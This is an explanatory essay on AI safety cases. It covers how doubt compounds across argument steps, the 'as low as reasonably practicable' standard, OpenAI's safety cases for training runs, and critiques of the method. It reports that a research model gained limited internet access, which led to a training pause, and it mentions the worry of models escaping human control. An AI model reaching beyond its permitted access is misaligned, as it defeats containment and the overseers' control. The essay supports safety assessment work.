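The conclusion depends on all five. If the testers forgot to give the model a tool that real hackers use, its failure in step 4 proves very little.

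### How doubts add up

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each step, given the steps before it. If the doubts are independent, the confidence in the whole argument is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77%. With ten such steps it would be about 60%. To be 95% confident in a five-step argument, the assessor needs about 99% confidence in each step.

Dependence makes less difference here than it did with the reactor pumps. If the five doubts never overlap, the overall confidence falls to 75%. If they all have the same cause, such as a testing team that is careless at every step, it rises to 95%, because the steps then either all fail or all hold.

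A confidence of 77% does not mean a 23% chance of disaster, since a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a million if the argument holds and 1 in 1,000 if it does not. The overall chance is then

0.77 × 0.000001 + 0.23 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00023

or about 1 in 4,300. As with the "unsinkable" ship, almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so the developer would gain far more by strengthening the weakest step than by refining the 1 in a million.

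A safety margin can strengthen a step. If the model is far below the dangerous level, moderately weak elicitation or a moderately useful new tool will not change the conclusion. If a wider margin raises the confidence in steps 3 and 5 from 95% to 99%, the overall confidence rises to about 84%. No margin on the test tasks helps with step 1, because the developer may have overlooked a kind of attack that the tasks do not measure.

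A developer can make a second argument, for example that its safeguards would stop an attacker even if the model were capable. If that argument also has 77% confidence and is independent of the first, the chance that at least one holds is about 95%. Engineers use defence in depth for the same reason. But if the arguments share one of their five steps, such as trust in the same testing team, the chance falls to about 92%.

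The 95% in all these calculations is a judgement, and assessors may be overconfident in every step. Multiplying the probabilities is still useful because steps that each sound convincing can together leave more doubt than readers notice.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

In Britain, a safety case for a dangerous plant must often show both that a risk is below a limit and that the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable". A risk meets this test when reducing it further would take money, time or trouble grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case over a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed.

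Suppose a safeguard would save an average of 0.1 lives over a plant's lifetime, and the regulator values each life at £2 million. The benefit is £200,000. If "grossly" means ten times, the operator must install the safeguard unless it costs more than £2 million.

An AI developer could apply this standard without a precise estimate of the total risk. Imagine a filter that costs $10 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If that chance is p, the tenfold rule requires the filter whenever

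10 × ½ × p × $1 trillion > $10 million

which means whenever p is above 1 in 500,000. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100 and someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 would disagree about nearly everything else, but both would have to install the filter.

Meeting the standard does not show that the remaining risk is tolerable. A company might adopt every affordable safeguard and still have a model too dangerous to release, which is why British nuclear regulators also set an upper limit on risk. Under the EU Code, by contrast, the release decision depends on whether the risk is acceptable, so a developer already within its own limit can apparently decline a cheap measure that would reduce the risk further.

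### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Models can cause harm before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that risks now emerge during development. AISI wants to help the industry agree on good practice, not impose requirements.

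OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 28 September, during the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wants structured safety documentation to be required for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

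The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu, describes the procedure. The documentation covers how the developer trains the model to behave well, confines it during training, and monitors what it does. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The senior leaders who review the case include the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. OpenAI was still introducing these measures in September.

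By November OpenAI had extended the approach to release. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it describes safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

Dissenting reports are useful only if staff feel free to write them honestly. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety-case programme. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that how the company handled the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the company's safety team, quit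 at about the same time and argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants.

### Judgement and stamps of approval

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, argues against relying on safety cases to decide how fast AI should advance. In the system Westover considers, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development if it cannot. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the cases would rest on "unprincipled judgements". Companies are under heavy pressure to continue and would probably keep releasing dangerous models, "but now with a stamp of approval". Auditors with no clear standard could also favour some companies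 over others.

Westover also thinks such a system would act too late, and compares it to driving towards a cliff with a plan to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake early, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. This is an argument for a wide safety margin, which a safety case could include. OpenAI's plan to require a case before training also lets a company stop earlier than a check at release would. The plan does less to address another of Westover's worries, that thieves could steal a company's research methods and build a dangerous model themselves.

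Safety engineers know the danger of safety cases that merely confirm what everyone already believes, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

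Feakins and colleagues at the University of York blame the way AI developers use safety cases rather than the method itself. They object that in most AI safety cases, developers start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the case. They also find a gap in AISI's template, which offers evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack but no argument for why that evidence is enough.

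Feakins and colleagues propose starting the safety case when development starts and updating it until the developer retires the model. A developer worried about biological weapons might then change the training data instead of waiting to test what the model has learned. The case would be less likely to become a rubber stamp, because it would influence decisions while they were still easy to change. Feakins and colleagues credit existing AI cases with rigorous testing, and think those tests could form an important part of a better case.

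But starting earlier does not fill the gaps in the science. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first define the system's boundaries and operating conditions, and usually assume that people will use it as intended. They can do this fairly well for an airliner, but a general-purpose model may run inside software its developer has never seen, for users who are trying to misuse it. Long, a doctoral student in York's safety-assurance community, concludes that it is unclear how to apply the established methods to advanced AI, or whether they would work.

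Defenders of safety cases can reply that judgement is unavoidable and that a written case at least exposes it. If a developer writes down the five steps of an inability argument, a critic can identify the weakest one and ask for better evidence, which isn't possible when the decision to release is unexplained. This reply is strongest when the reviewers are independent and can stop a release. At OpenAI, the leaders with a veto all work for the company, while the EU's AI Office is independent but has only begun to ask questions.

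Westover agrees that risk assessment matters and wants researchers to develop a proper science of it. In the meantime, Westover proposes, among other measures, a law barring companies from using any AI model for AI research until it is six months old. Regulators could enforce this fixed margin of time without estimating any probability. If capabilities double every four months, the models used for AI research would be about 2.8 times less capable than the newest ones. Nobody has shown that a factor of 2.8 is enough, so the choice of six months is also a judgement, though a company would find it harder to adjust to favour a particular model.
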